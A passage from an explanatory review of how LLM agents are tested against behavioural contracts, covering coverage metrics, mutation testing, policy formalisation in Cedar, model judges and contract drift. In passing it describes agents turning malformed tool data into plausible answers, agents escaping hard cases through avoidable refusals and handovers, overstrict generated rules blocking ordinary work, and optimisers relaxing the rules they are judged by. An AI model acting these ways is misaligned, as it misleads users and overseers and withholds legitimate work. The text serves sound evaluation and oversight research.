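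Many of the missed obligations were two or more handovers away from the entry agent. Others seem to have been impossible to meet, because the extraction listed some handovers as tools that the test program couldn't call. A team that demands 100% coverage would first have to remove the impossible obligations.

The 9% for restricted tools counts attempted calls, so lower is better. It depends heavily on one system with 132 restrictions, of which the tests broke 6. In the other nine systems, the tests broke 17 of 116, or 15%. Some of the 225 unbroken restrictions may have held only because the test message gave the agent no reason to call the restricted tool. The paper gives no totals that would separate these from restrictions that held when the agent did have a reason. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation only once and present the results as a sign of feasibility.

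Meeting these criteria shows little about whether an agent follows contracts on the order of steps. A suite can exercise the refund tool, the lookup tool and the policy service without checking whether the approval came before the payment. The criteria also don't cover the content of answers. When the tester made a tool return malformed data, the airline agents sometimes turned it into a plausible answer, and the tests still passed because the agents had called the right tool and hadn't crashed.

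### AgentAssay's five measures

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, measures coverage along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Measure |
|---|---|
| Tools | tools used, divided by tools available |
| Decision paths | distinct sequences of actions and tools, divided by the estimated number of possible ones |
| States | 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*), for *n* distinct simplified states and an expected number *λ* |
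| Boundaries | tool parameters tried near their extreme values, divided by all such boundaries |
| Models | models tested, divided by models the agent should support |

The overall score is the fifth root of their product, so a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero.

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows an estimate that ecologists use for undiscovered species. If a suite has produced *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ twice, the estimated total is

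*d* + *f*₁² / (2 *f*₂).

If a suite has found 12 paths, 6 of them seen once and 3 seen twice, the estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, and path coverage is 12/18, or 67%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimated total rises to 13 + 49/6, or about 21, and coverage drops to 61%. Coverage drops even though the suite has tested more, because the new path suggests that many others are still undiscovered.

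None of the five dimensions refers to a contract. An agent that pays before looking up the order uses the same tools as one that looks up the order first. The wrong sequence counts as an additional path, so a violation can raise coverage.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Coverage measures what a test suite exercises, but not whether the suite would notice a fault. Mutation testing checks whether it would. A tester makes copies of the system, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if it detects the change, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

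AgentAssay creates mutants in twelve ways, which change the prompt (e.g. by dropping an instruction), the tools (e.g. by removing one), the model (e.g. by using an older version) or the context (e.g. by cutting it short). An agent's behaviour varies between runs anyway, so one different answer does not kill a mutant. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed only if the test verdict changes, the pass rates differ significantly, or the outputs or traces shift significantly. The last condition is generous because it also counts harmless shifts, such as slightly longer traces.

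Some mutants behave exactly like the original, for instance when the tester replaces a word in the prompt with a synonym. No suite can kill these, so they should not count in the score. Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference. As he acknowledges, this can also exclude real but subtle faults and so inflate the score. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a coding agent writes a plausible but faulty version of the prompt, and the mutant counts only if a probe confirms that the fault takes effect. In the paper's experiments, 87% of the planned mutants passed this check.

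### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Bhardwaj states that tests with higher coverage are more likely to detect faults, and cites his experiments as validation. But the results he cites are for token use, cost and latency. They include no coverage values, mutation scores or counts of detected faults, and he says experiments with planted regressions are still in preparation.

For ordinary software, *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites work by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so coverage and effectiveness can rise together without one causing the other. The same review reports better support for mutation testing, since suites that kill more mutants also tend to find more real faults.

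Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in the ten systems from their coverage study. The mutants include removed delegations, lifted restrictions, swapped instructions and tools that return errors. They compared four suites on 1,084 mutants, with 29,601 agent runs in total. The full suite had a test for every obligation, and the other three were meant to resemble common practice. Each cell gives the share of detectable mutants that the suite killed, by three criteria:

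| Suite | Different tools or delegations | Different outcome or order of steps | Forbidden call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full structural suite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tests near the entry agent | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of the full suite | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

The last column is the most relevant to contracts, because a forbidden call breaks an authorisation contract. The three smaller suites missed 44% to 60% of these mutants, since they contained few or no tests that encourage an agent to use a restricted tool.

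The full suite scores 100% by construction, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh say, because a mutant counts as detectable only if some test in that suite detects it. The suites also differ in size. On the airline helpdesk, the full suite has 13 tests, the suite with one or two tests per agent has 5, and the random suite has about one. The comparison shows that small suites miss many planted faults, but it does not show that tests chosen for coverage detect more faults than the same number of other tests would.

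Some kills may also happen by chance. A test kills a mutant if at least two of three runs differ from the original's usual behaviour. An unchanged agent that departs from that behaviour in 20% of runs would meet this condition about 10% of the time.

Among the fault types, removed restrictions had the lowest scores, with the smaller suites killing 19% to 28% of these mutants by the outcome criterion. The paper attributes this to the mutation silently adding a capability, but elsewhere it says that the tool stays uncallable after this mutation. If the tool does stay uncallable, many of the missed mutants would be harmless, and the low scores would be less worrying.

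In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. They looked at the harness (the software around the model), particularly the code that depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44% of the lines in that code and killed 34% of the mutants planted there. Coverage and mutation score rise together across the ten projects, from 5% and 4% in RD-Agent to 93% and 71% in Kimi Code. Part of this link is automatic, because a test can't kill a mutant in a line it never runs. But projects with similar coverage can have different mutation scores, as in OpenHands (55% coverage, 42% mutation score) and OpenClaw (57% and 53%).

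They also built HarnessTester, which uses contracts between parts of the harness to generate tests. Such a contract specifies data structures, preconditions and the order in which components interact. Its tests detected 43 of 250 bugs from the projects' history, compared with 2 for the best alternative. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. This is the best evidence here that contracts help find real faults. But the contracts concern the harness, not the agent's conduct, and HarnessTester may differ from the alternatives in more than the coverage it reaches.

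*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) did control for the size of the test set, and found that sets covering more of a prompt's requirements still detected more faults. It tested code that a model had written from the prompt, not an agent that acts through tools.

None of these studies shows that suites with higher contract coverage find more violations by agents than other suites of the same size. A tester could check this by drawing many suites of 30 tests from a large pool and comparing each suite's coverage with the number of planted faults it catches. For now, the case for contract coverage is that a suite can't find a violation of a contract it never triggers. Low coverage is therefore a reliable sign that some contracts are untested, but high coverage gives much weaker grounds for confidence.

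### Violations of contracts that nobody wrote

Coverage also depends on which contracts are listed. The earlier suite of 20 emails triggered three of five contracts. If the shop deleted the progress and containment contracts, coverage would rise from 60% to 100% with no change to the tests or the agent.

A suite built from observed violations can't reveal that a contract is missing, because the framework creates a replay only when a contract breaks. Suppose no contract checks which account receives a refund, and the agent pays 80 euros into a fraudster's account after a proper lookup and approval. Every contract holds, so the run produces no replay and no failure signature. The set-cover method then has no test for this failure to select, and the suite may still reach full coverage.

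*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) shows how large such gaps can be. The study derived safety rules from the cases in existing benchmarks, then generated new cases of unsafe tool use. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini as the model, the rules did not cover 56.4% of the new cases. A simpler method of generating cases gave a figure of 31.8%, so the measured gap depends on how thoroughly testers search for uncovered cases.

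Planted faults can help find a missing contract if the tester reads the traces of the mutants that survive. For example, the tester could remove the instruction to pay only the account on file. If a trace then contains a payment to another account and every contract still holds, a contract is missing. If no trace contains such a payment, the suite may lack a test that would provoke one. The method finds only the gaps that someone thinks to plant a fault for, and testers may choose faults that are easy to detect. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, used only faults designed to be visible in the trace and relevant to the criteria of an existing test.

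## Where contracts come from and what they miss

Most contracts start as a sentence in a policy document that somebody has to translate into a formula. The checker enforces only that formula, so it applies a mistranslated rule every time and cannot enforce a rule that nobody has translated.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the shop's policy contains the sentence "Refunds above 100 euros need a manager's approval." In the process that Xiao and colleagues describe for ContrAgent, it becomes a contract in four stages:

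1. A language model drafts a formula with placeholders, such as ¬P W Q. Here P stands for "refund above 100 euros" and Q for "manager's approval".
2. A program replaces the placeholders with predicates from ContrAgent's fixed list. P becomes "the agent calls the refund tool with an amount above 100", and Q becomes "the approval tool's result matches 'approved'".
3. ContrAgent turns the finished formula back into plain language.
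4. A person compares this with the policy and approves or corrects it.

The fixed list keeps the model from inventing a test the checker can't run, but the model can still write the wrong rule. The formula above applies to each refund separately, so an agent could pay 160 euros on one order as two refunds of 80 without asking a manager.

The plain-language version may not reveal the problem. If it reads "no refund above 100 euros happens before a manager approves", the reviewer will probably accept it, because it is as ambiguous as the original sentence. Short test traces work better, since each one has to pass or fail:

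| Trace | What the shop wants | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 80 euros, no approval | pass | pass |
| Approval, then a refund of 160 euros | pass | pass |
| Refund of 160 euros, no approval | fail | fail |
| Two refunds of 80 euros on one order, no approval | fail | pass |

A reviewer who tried only the first three would accept the formula. It is also awkward to repair, because ContrAgent's published list has no predicate that adds up refund amounts. The engineer would have to write one or substitute a stricter rule, such as requiring approval for any second refund in a session.

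Xiao and colleagues tested only contracts that people had already reviewed, so their results don't show how often the drafts were wrong. They leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. Even published formulas can be wrong. For example, their rule on reconfirming after an untrusted read leaves out the read.

### What a verifier can prove about a generated policy

*AutoCedar* reports error rates for access rules in the Cedar language. The system separates deciding what the requirements mean from writing a policy that meets them. A model first proposes small pieces of Cedar, each stating one requirement, and a reviewer approves or rejects each piece. A program then combines the approved pieces into a target with two limits. The floor contains the requests that the final policy must allow, and the ceiling contains all the requests it may allow. The model writes the policy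 only after this target is set.

The paper's example is an app on which a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Cedar's analysis tool translates the policy and the target into logical formulas and compares them for every possible request. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand, the tool returned a request by the producer to download an embargoed track, which the policy wrongly allowed. After such a failure, the model receives the wrongly allowed request and an instruction to tighten the policy.

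This works very well when the target is correct. On 221 tasks that came with a target, two models each reached a passing policy every time. In a harder test with 200 written requirements, AutoCedar had to build the targets itself. A separate program had compiled a reference policy for each requirement.

| Method | Policies finished | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the policy directly | 200 | 132 (66%) |
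| AutoCedar | 197 | 178 (89%) |

All 197 finished policies passed verification, but 19 of them, nearly one in ten, were wrong because the target they were checked against was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denies, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. A shop's own documents could produce more errors, because a model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, making them more explicit than real policies tend to be.

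The researchers also derived 316 access requests from requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of them correctly, compared with 109 for direct generation. Of the 48 failures, 46 were requests that AutoCedar's vocabulary couldn't express.

Some decisions remain with the reviewer because no verifier can make them:

- What the words refer to. If the vocabulary records "band member" as a label on a user, a member of any band can download the album. No later check detects this, since the target and the policy use the same label.
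- How a sentence relates to the others. "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer separate access, or it could mean that a band member must also be the producer.
- Whether a list is complete. "Refund lost parcels" doesn't say whether damaged parcels qualify, so AutoCedar asks the reviewer whether the policy lists every permitted case.

The reviewer can be a person or another model. In a 14-person study, participants preferred AutoCedar's policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 comparisons. This doesn't show how many faulty pieces a reviewer would catch.

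*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from June 2026, uses no reviewed target. A model writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. A deterministic program then checks the syntax, confirms that the rules fit the tools' schema, and looks for contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. A second model judges whether the rules mean the same as the documents. If the first model wrote a refund limit of 2,000 euros where the policy says 200, the deterministic checks would not detect the error.

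The test replayed recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. The policy had 88 rules, which GPT-5.2 had first drafted for an earlier study. That study's researchers had coded 23 of them by hand. The generated rules blocked more runs than the hand-coded ones had flagged, and the paper attributes this to wider coverage of the policy.

However, on ordinary tasks without an attack, the generated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Two rules fired 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a change, and the other requires confirmation of the change. If the recorded agents had nobody to ask, they could not have complied, which is the problem Kekatos and colleagues found in AgentDojo. A policy that forbade every change would have blocked all 259 runs. Because the test gives no rate of wrongful blocks, it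 shows only that the generated rules are strict, not that they are right. The paper acknowledges that developers may disable protections that are too strict.

### Contracts drafted from code

Policy documents don't contain every rule. In the medical test, a model had to copy some constraints from the tools' source code, such as the requirement that certain orders have the priority "stat". *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* used 90 past bugs at Google to examine how well a model can recover contracts from code.

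An agent received the repaired version of a file, without its tests or any description of the bug. It wrote in plain language what each function requires and guarantees, and then wrote tests. The researchers ran those tests on the faulty version. With five attempts per bug, the agent caught 63.2% of the bugs at least once, compared with 53.4% for an agent that wrote tests directly. With one attempt, the figures were 41.1% and 36.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

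In 61.1% of single attempts, the generated contract included the condition that the bug violated, which the study calls "contract coverage". For 78.9% of the bugs, at least one of five attempts produced such a contract. A model judged coverage by majority vote over five runs.

The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of the runs where a contract covered it and 19.4% of the runs where none did. Part of this gap may be because some bugs are easier both to describe and to catch. Even when a contract covered the bug, the tests missed it in nearly half of the runs, often because they used overly simple inputs or skipped the relevant condition.

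In 141 runs, the contract omitted the condition and the tests missed the bug:

| What the contract left out | Runs |
|---|---|
| A whole function | 35 |
| Error handling | 32 |
| How the code transforms data | 27 |
| Exact constants or formats | 25 |
| Order of execution, prohibitions or boundaries | 22 |

A contract for the refund tool that describes a successful payment but not a timeout would have the second kind of gap.

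The study covers ordinary code, not agent behaviour, and the model always read the repaired version of the code. A shop that drafts contracts from a faulty tool may write the fault down as a rule. The same can happen with recorded runs, which ContrAgent also accepts as a source. If the old agent always paid before looking up the order, a contract learned from its recorded runs may permit this.

### What a contract library leaves out

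A contract library misses a violation either because a predicate gave the wrong answer or because no contract covered the case. Xiao and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the replay mentioned earlier, in which their contracts detected 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs. The most influential predicate checked whether the agent's main action had succeeded. Replacing its answers with the correct ones raised detection to 75.4%, or about 16 more runs.

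They attribute the remaining quarter, more than 1,300 runs, to missing contracts. The experiment corrected only one predicate, so it doesn't rule out errors in the others. But missing contracts are the more plausible explanation, because most of the important predicates in SOPBench depend on whether the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded, which the checker can read directly from the trace.

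The share of unsafe runs detected also varied between models. The contracts caught all 14 unsafe runs by GPT-5 but only 54.7% of the 95 by gemini-2.5-flash. In the live test, the same contracts kept gemini-2.5-flash safe on 98% of the forbidden tasks. The two sets of runs differ, so a library's success in one test doesn't guarantee similar results in another. False alarms were less of a problem, affecting less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models and at most 4.5% for the others.

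Adding contracts would close some of these gaps, but not those where the harm comes from the meaning of a text. Suppose the helpdesk agent looks up an order, correctly finds that no refund is due, and tells the customer that the warranty has expired when it has a year left. Every tool call is correct, and the email tool receives a valid address and some text. The same calls could carry an insult, dangerous advice about a faulty heater, or a promise of 500 euros.

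ContrAgent can search the agent's text for patterns, which may catch a card number or the word "guarantee" but will miss a promise in unexpected wording. Xiao and colleagues describe the unsafe R-Judge records that their contracts missed as semantic, meaning that the harm depends on what the text means, and say that such harms need a separate check on content.

### The case for a model as judge

A language model can judge these texts even if no one has listed the possible harms in advance, and it can apply open terms such as "refunds in justified cases". AgentPex, a grading system that doesn't rely on fixed contracts, found procedural violations in 83% of the Claude runs that τ²-bench had scored as full successes. ContrAgent's contracts for τ²-bench had to leave out some of the benchmark's rules.

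R-Judge provides the best evidence for model judges. The benchmark scores evaluators by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ContrAgent's contracts scored 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini 2 model as judge and retrieves relevant examples from earlier cases, scores higher still. So a well-designed judge can beat contracts at this task, even though the contracts came from the benchmark's own list of risks. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its score probably understates what a single newer judge would achieve.

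Results are less consistent when a model does the enforcing or judging. In the live SOPBench test, results under contracts varied by at most 0.4 percentage points per domain between trials, compared with 2 to 4 points when a prompt or a guard model enforced the procedure. The judge in the Google study gave consistent verdicts at least 90% of the time when it compared test suites. That is enough for averaging over many runs, but it complicates regression testing because a new failure may come from the judge rather than the agent.

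Repeating the judgement reduces random errors. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right 99.1% of the time, at five times the cost. But if the judge always misreads a certain kind of promise, all five verdicts on that kind will be wrong.

### Predicates that call a model

A contract can combine both methods by letting a model answer one predicate inside an otherwise exact formula. For example, let *promise* be true if a model finds that the agent's reply promises a payment. The rule "never promise a payment before approval" is then

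¬promise W approval.

The checker still handles the order of events exactly, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model's answers. Errors add up because the rule examines every reply until an approval arrives. If the model wrongly finds a promise in 2% of replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten replies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. A single false alarm marks the rule as permanently violated and fails the whole run. A person should review such failures before they count.

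The step record should contain the model's answer and version, so that a later replay gives the same verdict. Letting the model add restrictions is also safer than letting it grant permissions. Let *D* be true if an action passes the deterministic conditions, and *M* if the model approves it. If the mediator allows only actions for which *D* ∧ *M* holds, an email that deceives the model still can't cause a refund above the 200-euro limit.

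In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) passes a run only if it satisfies both the deterministic checks and a model's assessment against a written scoring guide. A third verdict, "indeterminate", applies when the model can't decide. Song counts it as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately. Song also wants a deterministic check for every safety rule, so the model mainly assesses matters such as the quality of an explanation.

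### Acceptable outcomes instead of a fixed sequence

A contract can also be too narrow. Suppose the shop requires every run to follow the exact steps of one good run: look up the order, query the policy service, refund, confirm. An agent that queries the policy service first, or offers a replacement the customer prefers, would fail without doing anything wrong.

Song therefore specifies a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. For a lost parcel, the class might include an approved refund, a replacement, or a handover to a clerk if the carrier's data is unavailable. The contract specifies the order of steps only where order matters, such as requiring approval before payment.

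One of Song's examples allocates 1,300 kilowatts of power demand to two sites with capacities of 1,000 and 500. A test that accepts only 1,000 and 300 would reject a split of 850 and 450, which is equally valid. The contract instead checks that the amounts add up to 1,300 and that neither site exceeds its capacity.

The class must distinguish missing information from a negative answer. In a second case, demand is 600 kilowatts, one site can supply 400, and the record for the other is missing. A program that takes the common shortcut of treating the missing record as zero will report a shortage of 200 kilowatts. Under Song's contract, the only acceptable outcome is to report that the evidence is insufficient. If the record exists and shows zero, the shortage is real and the program should report it. The helpdesk has the same problem when the carrier returns no tracking record, because the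 parcel may not be lost.

A broad class of acceptable outcomes creates a loophole, because an agent can always reach one by handing every case to a clerk. Song therefore counts avoidable refusals and handovers and sets a limit on them.

The power example is a small program without a language model, and Song made up the numbers in the other case study for illustration. The method may well be useful, but no one has yet measured whether it makes agents more reliable.

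### How contracts age

A contract can stop working although nobody has edited it. Song argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour come from outside the team that owns it, for example when a provider retires a model or another department revises a policy. The effect of such a change depends on which part of the contract it touches:

| Change | Effect on the contracts |
|---|---|
| The refund tool gets a new name | The approval rule never triggers, so it no longer restricts refunds |
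| The policy service answers "granted" instead of "approved" | The checker recognises no approval and blocks every refund |
| The shop lowers its limit from 200 to 150 euros | Refunds of 180 euros still pass |
| The shop gives the agent a tool for issuing vouchers | No refund contract covers the vouchers |

The second change will cause complaints within hours. The others may go unnoticed because they produce no violations. A shop can detect the first by counting how often each contract triggers and investigating if a refund rule suddenly stops triggering. A default that denies unknown tools would block the renamed tool and the vouchers until somebody writes rules for them.

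Song's remedy is to keep the contract separate from the software. Each rule has a permanent identifier, which tests and mediator settings use to refer to it. The contract contains no tool names, and its rules don't refer to the tests or settings. If the refund tool gets a new name, an engineer updates the mediator settings without changing the rule. If the refund limit changes, the policy's owner issues a new version of the contract, and the team updates the affected tests.

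Someone then has to diagnose each violation in live use. The agent may have broken a good rule, the tests may lack a scenario for an existing rule, or the contract may not cover the situation. In the last case, somebody has to decide what the agent should have done. Song forbids automatic optimisers from changing the criteria they are judged by, because relaxing a rule is often the easiest way to reduce violations.

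AutoCedar makes corrections easier by recording which sentence each rule came from. For example, if a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the system withdraws approval for the affected rule, asks the model for a new one, and keeps the other approvals. It then checks the new policy against the whole revised target. For now, it can resume only with the original document, so a changed requirement has to be entered as a correction to the old text.

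The world can also change while the policy and the tools stay the same. During a strike, the carrier might mark thousands of delayed parcels as "lost". Each refund would follow a proper lookup and approval, but the shop would be paying for parcels that arrive a week later. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of failure with a separate check that current conditions still match those the agent was approved for. In its example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms follows its instructions, but one room is closed for a medical procedure. The robot can learn this only by observing the building, so checking the plan against the instructions would not reveal it.

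They claim that safe agents need three separate layers of checks, on the plan, on current conditions and on the execution. But they also say that a single component covering all three would contain the layers implicitly. The argument is therefore more convincing about when checks must happen than about how many components an agent needs. They say that contracts weaken as conditions drift, and list this as an open problem. The helpdesk could start with a simple rule: if the share of parcels marked "lost" rises far above its usual level, refunds go to a clerk until somebody has spoken to the carrier.
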